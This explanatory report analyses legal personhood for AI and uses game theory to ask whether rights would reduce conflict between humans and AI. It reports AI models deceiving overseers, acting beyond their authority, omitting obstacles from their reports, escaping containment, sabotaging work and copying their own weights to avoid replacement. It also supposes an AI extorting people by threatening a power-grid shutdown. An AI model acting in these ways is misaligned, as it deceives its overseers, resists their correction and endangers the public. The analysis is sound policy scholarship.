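# Would human-equivalent rights expose advanced AI systems to ransom or destruction?

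## What would human-equivalent rights for an AI system include?

Legal personhood for artificial intelligence is the proposal that the law should treat some AI systems as persons, meaning entities that hold rights and duties in their own name, rather than as property. Lawyers have argued about it since at least the early 1990s. Most of the argument concerns what AI systems deserve, or who should pay when they cause harm. But rights also have strategic effects, because they change what a person can own and lose, what happens to anyone who attacks that person, and what others will give up to keep that person safe. An AI system with human-equivalent rights, the full set of basic rights that the law gives a human being, would face all of these changes at once, and it isn't obvious that they would make it safer overall.

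To see who could threaten whom, suppose a state recognises as a person an AI system that runs the power grid for a region of two million people. The system matches supply to demand minute by minute and buys electricity from generators. It keeps a fee for this work and has a few million dollars in its own account. Its weights, the stored numbers that make up the trained model and allow it to be run again, are kept in two data centres.

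A criminal gang could break into the data centres, lock up the weights and demand money for releasing them. It could demand this from the AI, which has an account, from the regional government, or from people who have come to care about the system. The payment would be a ransom, which is a concession someone makes to prevent a threatened harm or stop one already under way. The gang has some reason to keep the system intact, because it can't sell back a system it has destroyed.

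An opponent who simply wants the system gone, unlike one seeking ransom, makes no demand that the AI could pay to satisfy. This opponent could be a hostile state that wants to black out the region, a competitor, or people who fear what the AI will be able to do in five years. The AI's money helps against such opponents only to the extent that it buys better security.

The AI could also be the one making the threat. If it runs a power grid, it can turn off the heating in January. One side's leverage is the harm it can do to the other by acting, or merely by ceasing to act, so an AI that runs a grid has a great deal of leverage whatever its legal status.

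The same right can affect three risks differently: that an AI is extorted, that it is destroyed, and that it extorts others. If an AI has a bank account, a gang can extort money from it, but a hostile state has hardly any new motive to destroy it. The AI also has money to lose if it blackmails its customers and a court fines it.

### Kinds of person and groups of rights

Most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which hold neither. When an object does damage, the law looks for a subject behind it, such as the maker of the faulty car or the owner of the dog. AI systems count as objects everywhere that laws have ruled on the matter, according to Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*

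Subjects, or legal persons, come in two kinds. A human being is a natural person, whose basic rights the state recognises and may not revoke. A company is a corporate person, which the state creates and may dissolve. Alexander and colleagues stress that both are full legal persons, and that they differ in where their status comes from, since the law creates companies but human beings exist independently of it. They apply this distinction to rivers. Several countries have given rivers legal personality, but the legal person is an organisation with duties towards the river, which a legislature can abolish without abolishing the river itself.

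Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes two leading theories in the dispute over what makes something a legal person. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that bears legal rights or duties, so almost anything could be one. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate elements, such as fundamental rights or the capacity to be liable. The bundle theory is more useful here because a gang or a hostile state will respond to the particular rights an AI system has, not to whether it is called a legal person.

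Human-equivalent rights for an AI system fall into three groups. Protective rights are rights not to be deleted, altered or harmed without good reason; some authors call them basic negative rights. Private-law rights are rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Political rights include voting and standing for office.

A company already has the private-law rights, and the law could extend them to an AI system without much upheaval. Lawrence Solum, who wrote a pioneering article on the subject three decades ago, told Boise State Public Radio (2026) that the law might recognise AI systems as "limited-purpose legal persons" that sue, own shares and write cheques, and that this "could happen tomorrow if someone wanted it to". Companies also have some protections. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, quoted in *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018), lists privacy, legal counsel, free speech,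 equal protection and freedom from unreasonable searches. Companies can't vote, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out.

Companies and natural persons differ more in the protective group of rights. According to Alexander and colleagues, international law and the laws of most states give anyone recognized as a natural person a right to life and due process, freedom from slavery, and freedom of conscience and speech. A company has no right to life, and its shareholders own it and can sell it or wind it up without committing a crime. The grid AI could therefore have had its bank account and supply contracts as a corporate person. Human-equivalent rights mainly add protection from being deleted or owned, plus the vote.

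Each addition is hard to apply to software. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) raises the concern that if AI systems had political rights, a single company could produce very large numbers of digital voters by copying them. Copying also complicates protective rights. If the grid AI's weights are stored in two data centres and somebody wipes one of them, it is unclear whether anyone has died. Alexander and colleagues would consider personhood only for "suitably individuated" systems, and they leave open which systems or instances qualify.

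### The law in late 2026

As things stand, the grid AI would be property. Lawyers haven't settled whether an AI system is a product, a service, a platform or something else, but under current American law it is not a person. Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 to keep it that way, according to AI Frontiers, and four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

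The commentary describes all four as bans, though the texts differ. Idaho's 2022 statute, codified as Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2023), provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's is the most thorough. Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars every court, legislature and rule-making body in the state from granting or recognising the legal personhood of an AI system. Its definition covers both the rights of an individual and the rights of "a person other than an individual", so the ban applies to both natural and corporate personhood.

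North Dakota and Tennessee passed milder laws. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) defines "person" in the state code to exclude AI, and Liebman notes that lawmakers had removed an outright prohibition from the draft. Tennessee's law of April 2026, which FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) summarises, is also a definition. A definition governs how courts read existing statutes, so it looks like a weaker obstacle than an outright prohibition to a later law that gives AI systems a particular right.

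For now this changes little, because AI systems had no rights to lose. On AI Frontiers' reading, the main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges Utah's statute as vague and unconstitutional on its face. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

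Other bills would go further but have made less progress. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient", deny them every form of personhood, attribute any assets they generate to the people responsible for them, and hold owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, chairs the House committee on technology. As a mid-December deadline approached, he said in News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that none of the AI bills before his committee was ready for a vote. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* has similar wording to Ohio's bill. In Oklahoma, a personhood bill passed the House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 and then stalled in the Senate, according to The Regulatory Review. Its author said in High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid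 Trump's order for states* (2026) that he may try again with new versions of his AI bills.

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found that the sponsors were motivated largely by religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable. The Oklahoma sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". This worry about liability is reasonable, but it has little to do with whether anyone would kidnap or destroy an AI system.

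In a resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robots, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. The status was meant to provide compensation and was closer to a company's legal status than to a human being's. Experts in AI and law objected publicly in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its position, and its resolution on liability for AI started from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality.

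### Controlling a company without being a person

Existing American company law may offer a way around all this. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that it already lets an algorithm exercise most of a company's rights. In LoPucki's account of the steps, which Yampolskiy reproduces, one person sets up a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, signs an operating agreement under which the company will act as an autonomous system determines, and then withdraws. The company then has no members, but it follows the system's decisions and can own property, sign contracts and go to court. It can also set up further companies and put other algorithms in charge of them.

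LoPucki finds the prospect of algorithms controlling companies alarming, partly because companies are so cheap to form. In some jurisdictions, forming one takes an hour and seventy dollars. If copies of one algorithm control companies in three jurisdictions, a court that revokes one company's charter leaves the other two untouched. The procedure doesn't require the algorithm to be intelligent, and Yampolskiy observes that it could be "just a few 'if' statements".

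The withdrawal is the step most open to doubt. LoPucki himself calls the resulting company only "potentially" perpetual, and many state statutes dissolve an LLC that goes too long without members. Still, AI Frontiers points out that the four enacted state laws don't address whether a non-person may run a corporation. Ohio's bill would void any appointment of an AI system as officer, director, manager "or similar role", and would bar AI systems from controlling property as well as from owning it.

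If the route works, the grid AI could get its bank account now, through a company, but it would still have no right to exist. Its weights would belong to somebody, possibly the company it runs, and wiping them would count as property damage.

### Moral status and legal status

Legal status depends on what courts will enforce, while moral status depends on whether an entity's interests count for its own sake, whatever the law provides. Whether present AI systems have moral status is an open question. Anthropic calls the moral status of its model, Claude, "deeply uncertain", as The Regulatory Review reports. According to the same article, no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. The article also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate put the odds of an AI system having any kind of inner experience in the next ten years at between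 25 and 30 percent.

Either status can change behaviour without the other. An engineer who believes that the grid AI can suffer might spend all her savings to ransom it, or refuse an order to delete it, even where the law treats it as equipment. A statute is unlikely to change her mind. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* makes a similar point about children, who probably won't become less attached to a chatbot because a legislature has declared it a non-person. Conversely, companies own property and pay fines although they feel nothing. AI Frontiers argues that an AI agent with goals of its own would need money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these could give it a reason to obey the law even if it can't feel fear. Similarly, a burglar who thinks the grid AI is just a machine will still take account of the prison sentence if the law treats deleting it as a killing.

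### Payoffs, equilibria and commitment

Game theory represents such incentives as payoffs, which are numbers that rank how good each outcome is for a player. In the table below, the grid AI and a single opponent each choose whether to attack the other. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the opponent's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Opponent leaves the AI alone | Opponent attacks |
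|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves the opponent alone** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **AI attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the opponent holds back, the AI gets 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the opponent attacks, the AI gets 2 by attacking and 1 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever the opponent does, and since the table is symmetrical, so does the opponent. Both attack and get 2 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone, yet both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual peace. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma, and Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two researchers who favour property and contract rights for advanced AI systems, use one to model conflict between humans and AI.

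A legal right changes one of the payoffs in the table. Suppose the law punishes whoever attacks a peaceful party, enough to lower the attacker's payoff from 4 to below 3. Mutual peace then becomes a Nash equilibrium too. Mutual attack remains one, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking (2) than by staying peaceful (1). The outcome now depends on what each side expects the other to do, which is an improvement but doesn't guarantee peace.

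A commitment problem arises when two sides would both like a deal but can't make it because one of them could profit by breaking it later. In the original table, a deal to leave each other alone is worth 3 to each side, but each could get 4 by breaking it, and both know this. Contracts and courts are a common remedy between people, but an AI system that is property can't sign a contract or sue on one.

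An expected shift in power can make the problem worse. Suppose the opponent expects the grid AI to be so much stronger in five years that the opponent's payoff will fall to 1. It may then prefer to fight today for a payoff of 2, even if the AI has done nothing hostile. This is called a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects the other side to be stronger later.

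## What threatens an AI system that has no rights?

As long as the grid AI is property, the most likely threat to its existence is its owner. An owner may copy, retrain, restrict, store or delete a system. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the state both tolerates these choices and enforces them against anyone who interferes. If an engineer smuggled out a copy of the weights to save the grid AI from deletion, the police would side with the owner.

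Property law protects the system from vandals, but that protection belongs to the owner and does little for the system once the owner no longer wants it.

Owners can have ordinary reasons to replace an AI system. Software companies routinely replace old versions with better ones, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Misalignment adds a stronger reason. Salib and Goldstein compare a system whose goals overlap 40 percent with its owner's to a replacement whose goals overlap 80 percent. The owner is entitled to all of the system's working time and earnings, so it loses whatever effort the system puts into its own goals. That loss grows as the system's work becomes more valuable, so an owner could replace a very capable system over a fairly small misalignment.

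### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI used its powers as an owner in September 2026, when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, GPT-6.1 didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal) reports that it also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but doesn't identify them.

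The model had improved in one respect because it was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to ease off when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its authority.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 from its customers, but none of this coverage reports that OpenAI deleted or retrained it. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not specify whether OpenAI built the new model from GPT-6.1's weights.

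A separate incident shows that an owner can go much further. On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be training offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Mint reports that OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1. According to Bloomberg, training resumed only after the company cut off the models' internet access.

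thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed much like the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 despite this fault, but held back another model partly because of how that model reported its work. GPT-6.2's fault may well have been milder. In both cases, OpenAI decided how much misbehaviour was too much, and neither model had legal standing to contest the decision.

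### Low, moderate and high power

Nothing in these reports suggests that GPT-6.1 tried to stop OpenAI from shelving it. Salib and Goldstein consider systems that could try, and they classify AI systems by how such an attempt would go. People can reliably control a low-power system, even when its interests conflict sharply with theirs. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. People can't reliably control a moderate-power system, but it could still lose a conflict with them. Salib and Goldstein describe a moderate-power system's abilities as roughly human-level, with wide margins on either side.

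Their example of a low-power system is GPT-4, which its owner could turn off instantly. OpenAI's models of late 2026 are harder to classify. Mint reports that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, could find new security flaws and devise attacks on secure systems without human help. In July, according to Free Press Journal, two OpenAI models escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI could still pause its models when it chose to, which suggests that they remain in the low-power class. But stopping one training run took two and a half hours, which casts doubt on how reliably OpenAI can stop them.

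Salib and Goldstein's argument also depends on the AI having goals that conflict with people's and reasoning strategically, meaning that it predicts what others will do and plans around it. They cite two studies in which researchers told AI models that other systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models introduced subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable their oversight mechanisms, or copied what they believed to be their own weights to another server. These results show that models can work out that replacement would frustrate a goal. They are weaker evidence that models have lasting goals of their own, because in at least one study the models were pursuing objectives set by the test.

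### The conflict game

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between two players, humans and AIs, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. They define an attack as anything that stops the other player from pursuing its goals. For humans, this includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

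| | Humans leave the AIs alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 3000, 3000 | 0, 5000 |
| **AIs attack** | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

If both sides hold back, each gets 3000, for a total of 6000, the highest in the table. If only the AIs attack, they take the resources humans would have used and get 5000, while humans get nothing. The total is lower because the attack destroys some of the value. The payoffs are reversed if only humans attack. If both attack, each gets 1000, and two thirds of the value of peace is lost.

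The game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the grid AI's earlier one. Attacking dominates, meaning it is the better choice for each side no matter what the other does. The AIs gain 2000 by attacking if humans hold back and 1000 if humans attack, and the gains for humans are the same. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium.

Four assumptions produce these payoffs:

1. Attacking can pay, because a successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used.
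2. Attacks have costs, including weapons, collateral damage and the risk of a counterattack.
3. Attackers have the advantage, so a side does better by attacking than by merely defending itself.
4. Mutual attack destroys more than an attack by one side.

Salib and Goldstein also expect any attack to be all-out. An AI that killed one chief executive to prevent its shutdown would face reprisals from a much larger group, and people who disabled an AI only temporarily would have to fear its return. Each side therefore has reason to make its victory permanent. This is a strong claim to make about every act that their model counts as a human attack. A company that retrains an AI to improve its work on spreadsheets isn't seeking a final victory over it, although the effect on the AI's old goals may be much the same.

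The risks of conflict also fall on people who had no part in starting it. If the grid AI's owner replaces it with a better system, the owner keeps the gain. But if the AI expects the police, the government and the army to support the owner, it has a reason to attack all of them. The owner has little incentive to consider the danger to them.

### Why punishment adds little

Salib and Goldstein argue that the threat of punishment wouldn't prevent such attacks if AI systems had no rights. A system without rights has no property for a court to take, and it already expects the harshest available penalty, deletion, even if it stays peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist George Stigler's point that capital punishment leaves no room for further deterrence, since a person already facing execution has little to fear from another conviction.

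In the earlier example with the grid AI, punishment did help, because the law punished either side for attacking a peaceful opponent. If AI systems have no rights, humans can lawfully attack the AI, so it should expect an attack. Its payoff is then 1000 for fighting and 0 for submitting. A court could reduce the 1000 only by punishing the AI after it had lost, and by then its owner would have deleted it anyway.

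This argument is weaker if the AI isn't sure what its owner will do. Suppose it sees a 60 percent chance of being deleted even if it behaves well. The threat of certain deletion then gives it some reason to behave, because it would lose a 40 percent chance of survival. An owner with a record of storing old models and bringing them back could deter misbehavior more effectively than one that always deletes them.

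An AI with a goal may also face outcomes worse than deletion. For instance, its owner could retrain it to work against that goal. This threat might deter the AI when the threat of deletion couldn't, but it would also give the AI an even stronger reason to escape its owner's control.

### If fighting is worse than giving in

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, though they acknowledge that it could be a game of chicken or a game of assurance. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is a common model of conflict without law and the hardest of these games to escape. That makes sense for testing whether a legal remedy is strong enough, but it is less helpful for judging how likely a war is, since the hardest case needn't be the most probable.

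In the game of chicken, each side wants the other to back down, but both do worst if neither does. The conflict game becomes chicken if the payoff for mutual attack falls from 1000 to minus 1000, perhaps because a war fought with engineered viruses and cyberattacks would leave both sides worse off than surrendering would.

| | Humans leave the AIs alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 3000, 3000 | 0, 5000 |
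| **AIs attack** | 5000, 0 | −1000, −1000 |

Attacking is no longer always the AIs' best choice. They still do better by attacking if humans hold back, but if humans attack, they now do better by giving in, since a payoff of 0 is better than minus 1000. Attacking is the better choice only if they think the chance of a human attack is below two thirds.

The side that commits itself first has the advantage. Suppose the grid AI sets the power to shut off automatically if anyone tampers with its weights, and then tells its owner. If the owner believes it, the humans do better to give in, because their payoff is 0 if they do and minus 1000 if they don't.

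Humans can commit themselves too, and arguably they already have, because the police and the courts are ready to enforce the owner's decisions. An AI that was certain they would do so would do best to submit. So the lack of rights that leads to war in the prisoner's dilemma could keep people safe in a game of chicken, though the AI would still end up with nothing.

If neither side manages to commit, chicken is hardly safer than the original game. It has another equilibrium, in which each side attacks with probability two thirds. Both sides attack at once four times in nine, and each gets 1000 on average, the same as it got from certain war in the prisoner's dilemma.

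The two sides might also have different amounts to lose. Suppose mutual attack gives humans a payoff of minus 1000 but gives the AIs 1000, because they would otherwise be deleted. The AIs then do better by attacking, whatever humans do, and humans who expect this do better by giving in. Having nothing to lose makes an AI hard to deter with punishments, and it also gives the AI an advantage over opponents who have a great deal to lose.

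The outlook is more hopeful in an assurance game, where each side prefers peace as long as it expects the other to keep it. The two sides would be in this position if a one-sided attack brought the attacker only 2500 because of the damage it did. If mutual attack is again worth 1000, each side does better by holding back whenever the chance that the other will attack is below one third. Two sides that suspect each other more than that could still end up fighting.

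Nobody has measured what an AI would gain from defeating humanity or lose in a war against it. Salib and Goldstein show that conflict is the rational outcome under a plausible set of assumptions, but not that those assumptions are correct.

### Ransom and other players

The players in this game can only attack or hold back. Neither can demand something in return for not attacking, so the game is a better model of destruction than of ransom.

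Simply adding such a demand to the original game wouldn't help the side that made it. If the AIs asked for 1000 to leave humans alone, they would still gain by attacking after humans had paid, so humans would refuse. A ransom demand succeeds only if the victim believes that refusing will bring the harm and that paying will prevent it. An owner who threatens to delete the grid AI unless it works harder has the same problem if the AI expects to be deleted next year however hard it works.

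In chicken, a side that could bind itself to carry out both its threats and its promises could do very well. Suppose the AIs demand 2000 and can commit themselves to attack if humans refuse and to hold back if humans pay. Humans who pay keep 1000 of the 3000 that peace would have given them. If they refuse, they get nothing by giving in to the attack and minus 1000 by fighting, so they should pay. The AIs then end up with 5000, as much as they could have gained from a successful attack. They could have demanded anything below 3000.

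The analysis so far treats humans as one player and AIs as another, but neither group may act as one. One company may want to delete a system that its competitor would gladly run. Salib and Goldstein themselves suggest that a misaligned AI might try to escape to its owner's competitor in exchange for resources or a little freedom. AI systems could also have conflicting goals and fight each other.

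Salib and Goldstein reply that theorists of war routinely treat whole nations as single players. They expect the law to make humans act as one, since officials will enforce an owner's rights by default and changing the law is slow. Many copies of one AI could likewise act as a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. Salib and Goldstein add that the first human-level system might draw investment away from any others, leaving only one AI player that mattered.

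The reply is reasonable for a confrontation between one AI and the state that supports its owner. But the suggestion that a single system will crowd out the rest looks doubtful, because Bloomberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are in a heated battle to build more advanced models.

A two-player game also leaves out a gang that locks up the grid AI's weights and demands money to release them. The gang could do this today, but it would have to send its demand to the owner. The owner would compare the ransom with the cost of restoring a backup or buying another system, and would owe the AI nothing if it refused to pay.

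## Would a right not to be shut down or deleted protect an AI system?

If an AI system's owner is the most likely threat to its existence, one remedy is to limit what owners may do. A law could give the grid AI protective rights that bar its owner from deleting it, changing its goals without its consent or needlessly setting back its work. Salib and Goldstein model such a law and find that it could bring peace, but only under narrow conditions and only if the AI believed the law would last.

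Under these rights, the owner may still make the grid AI work around the clock on tasks the owner chooses, and does not have to give it time or money to pursue its own goals. The owner could even give nearly all its computers to a better-aligned successor and leave the grid AI running on the rest, which Salib and Goldstein compare to starving it.

### Peace through exploitation

In this game, humans either exploit the AIs or leave them alone, and the AIs either obey or attack. The AIs' payoff again comes first in each cell.

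| | Humans leave the AIs alone | Humans exploit the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs obey** | 3000, 3000 | 1500, 3500 |
| **AIs attack** | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

Only one cell differs from the game without rights. When humans move against AIs that don't fight back, the AIs now get 1500 instead of 0 and humans get 3500 instead of 5000, because the threat of legal penalties makes owners treat AIs somewhat better on average.

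Humans still do better by exploiting, whatever the AIs do. They get 3500 instead of 3000 if the AIs obey, and 1000 instead of 0 if the AIs attack. AIs that expect exploitation get 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking, so they obey. The only Nash equilibrium is for humans to exploit and AIs to obey, and both sides prefer it to war.

AIs that expect humans to leave them alone do better by attacking, which gives them a payoff of 5000 rather than 3000. Humans are therefore safe only while they exploit the AIs, and Salib and Goldstein point out that people who became more altruistic towards AIs would put themselves in danger. Even a little altruism would be enough, because with these payoffs AIs do better by attacking once they think there is more than a one in five chance that humans will leave them alone.

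This happens partly because humans in the model have only two choices. They can exploit the AIs while being ready to fight them, since an attack then leaves each side with 1000, as in open war, or they can leave the AIs alone and be defenceless. In practice, a government could treat the grid AI generously and still guard against an attack. If the AI then got 2500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking, it would obey. Purely self-interested humans would have no reason to be so generous, but altruistic ones could do it safely.

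### When the right works

The AIs obey only if the right gives them more than the 1000 they could get by fighting. Humans go on exploiting only if this leaves them more than the 3000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Salib and Goldstein treat the right as a transfer, so that whatever the AIs gain from it, humans lose. Let P be the prize for a successful one-sided attack and T the transfer. Humans who exploit obedient AIs then keep P − T, and the two conditions are:

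T > 1000 and P − T > 3000

T must therefore be between 1000 and P − 3000, which is possible only if P is more than 4000. With a prize of 5000, any transfer between 1000 and 2000 works, and the table uses the midpoint, 1500.

Salib and Goldstein then lower the prize to 3999. The transfer would now have to be above 1000 and below 999, which is impossible, so no protective right can produce a safe equilibrium. Without rights the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and the danger of war is as real as before. The lower prize makes one-sided attacks worse for the attacker, but it also leaves humans with less to gain from exploitation, and so less to share with the AIs.

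Their conclusion from this, that under slightly different assumptions protective rights might have "no effect at all", is too strong. Suppose the prize is 3999 and the transfer is 1200. Humans get 2799 by exploiting obedient AIs, so they would rather leave obedient AIs alone. But AIs that humans leave alone will attack, humans who expect an attack will go back to exploitation, and AIs that expect exploitation will obey. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in the only equilibrium both sides choose at random, and the AIs attack about one time in six. That would be a terrible risk, but without the right an attack is certain. With a transfer of 1001, the AIs would attack only about one time in 500.

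The result also depends on humans losing as much from the right as the AIs gain. Storing the grid AI's weights might cost its owner very little and be worth a great deal to the AI. If the AIs gain 1200 from a right and humans lose 900, humans keep 3099 even when the prize is 3999, and both conditions hold. Salib and Goldstein call these rights only "roughly zero sum", and a fairly small departure from zero sum is enough to restore the safe equilibrium.

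### Promises that are costly to keep

A legislature that protects the grid AI this year can repeal the law next year. Salib and Goldstein assume that people are bound by the law in the short run but can change it over time. An AI that expects a repeal also expects humans to try to destroy it eventually. It therefore has the same reason to attack as an AI without rights, and humans who realise this will attack too.

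Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that require no sacrifice and don't bind the speaker. Many promises have this weakness, but humans also gain by breaking a promise not to delete an AI. If the AIs obey, humans can raise their own payoff from 3500 to 5000 by scrapping the right and attacking, and the AIs can work this out as easily as anyone.

Suppose an obedient AI gets 1500 if the right holds and 0 if humans repeal it and delete the AI, while fighting is worth 1000. Obeying is then better only if the AI puts the chance of betrayal below one third. If a more generous right were worth 1900 to the AI, obeying would be better up to a chance of about 47 percent, but humans would also gain 1900 rather than 1500 by breaking their promise. The promise is even harder to believe if the AI is growing more powerful, since humans may want to act while they can still win.

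A right that no government could revoke, like the basic rights of a natural person, might be more believable. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, suggest that in life-or-death conflicts only such rights may reliably make cooperation a Nash equilibrium. They leave the game theory to a companion paper and give no payoffs in this one.

Their suggestion would answer Salib and Goldstein if rights that are irrevocable in law were also irrevocable in practice. But Alexander and Simon acknowledge that a state can block people's access to their rights by refusing to recognise them or by withdrawing recognition, even though those people keep their rights in principle. An AI deciding whether to fight would care more about whether the police would stop someone from wiping its weights than about whether it kept its rights in principle.

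### The case against a right to survive

Several prominent people have the opposite worry, that humans would honor an AI system's right to survive even when they shouldn't. Such a right might make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system.

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino fear that people who think AI systems are conscious will give the systems the goal of preserving themselves. They argue that a sufficiently intelligent system with this goal would try to control humans or get rid of them. Safety might then require shutting down a whole class of systems, but if the systems had a right to survival, "the room to maneuver in compliance with law may be limited". Bengio and Elmoznino compare this to nuclear disarmament, which is hard even though nobody argues that the bombs have rights. *On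 Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a response to their article, quotes the main passage. Euronews (2026) reports that Bengio said at Davos in January 2026 that many people interact with AI systems in the "false belief" that the systems are like us.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, focuses on this kind of belief. In an August 2025 essay, excerpted in Willison (2025), he wrote that a development leading as far as AI citizenship would be "a dangerous turn in AI progress". He wants developers to build systems that never claim to suffer or to wish for a life of their own. *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious is ‘Dangerous’* (Jackson, 2025) reports that he also thinks giving AI systems moral consideration would worsen users' delusions and dependence. These concerns are mainly about the people who use AI, but they also apply to shutdown, as in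 the case of the engineer who might refuse an order to delete the grid AI.

At Davos in 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI systems to immigrants who enter a country virtually, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*. He urged countries to decide now whether to recognise AI systems as legal persons that can own property, bring lawsuits and run businesses. These private-law rights do not include a right to survive. Alexander and Simon cite a Davos panel with Harari and Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, for the view that granting robots rights and then building superintelligence would be "the dumbest thing we've ever done in human history".

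Bengio and Suleyman both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Alexander and Simon describe as Tegmark's project at the Future of Life Institute. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, lists faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations among its supporters. Three of its clauses matter here:

- Powerful AI systems must have mechanisms that let human operators "promptly shut them down".
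- Developers must not design systems that can resist shutdown.
- No one may grant AI systems legal personhood, or design them so that they deserve it.

The signatories call for both an off-switch and a ban on personhood, but the text contains no argument that an off-switch requires the ban.

### Suspending a natural person

Alexander and Simon argue that a right not to be shut down or deleted wouldn't protect an AI system. In their view, American law could require an off-switch even in an AI system that the state recognised as a natural person. They don't think present systems qualify as natural persons, and they take no position on whether anyone should build one that does. They write that a ban on building such systems may be the best plan, and that their own proposal is a fallback in case someone builds one anyway.

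They argue that human beings would keep their rights even if AI systems gained some. International treaties protect life and security of person, and a state can be responsible for failing to protect people from killers who don't work for it. If the grid AI were a natural person and became dangerous, a court would therefore have to balance its rights against those of the people it endangered. A court wouldn't have to do this if the AI were a corporate person, because the state can dissolve a corporate person.

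They then assume that an AI natural person would have a right to continuity of existence, as the counterpart of the human right to life. It would protect the system's stored state and identity and forbid permanent deletion. Using an off-switch wouldn't infringe this right, because the weights and current state would survive. Switching the system off would restrict its liberty, which is a lesser right that states restrict all the time. Alexander and Simon point out that computers run in clock cycles and so pause constantly, and that an off-switch makes one of these pauses longer.

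The distinction matters because a court that balances rights applies a proportionality test, which asks whether a restriction has a legitimate aim and whether a milder measure would achieve it. If suspending the grid AI makes it harmless, deleting it goes further than safety requires. Under this test, a court would almost always allow an off-switch but usually reject a kill-switch.

The response to Bengio and Elmoznino accepts proportionality but sees it as a reason to agree with them. Having to choose the mildest adequate safeguard leaves less margin for error, which is another reason not to build powerful AI agents that could have such rights. But the response also warns that withholding a right to self-preservation could make a misaligned system less willing to cooperate.

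### Due process and the human analogies

Due process governs how the government may carry out any action against the grid AI that proportionality allows. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told courts to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and the value of extra safeguards against it, and the government's interest. Suppose officials suspect that the grid AI is planning a blackout. The government has a very strong interest in keeping the heating on for two million people. The AI has less at stake than a prisoner would if it experiences nothing while suspended and wakes with its memory intact. Officials could also reverse a mistaken suspension. These factors favour suspending the AI quickly and holding a careful hearing afterwards.

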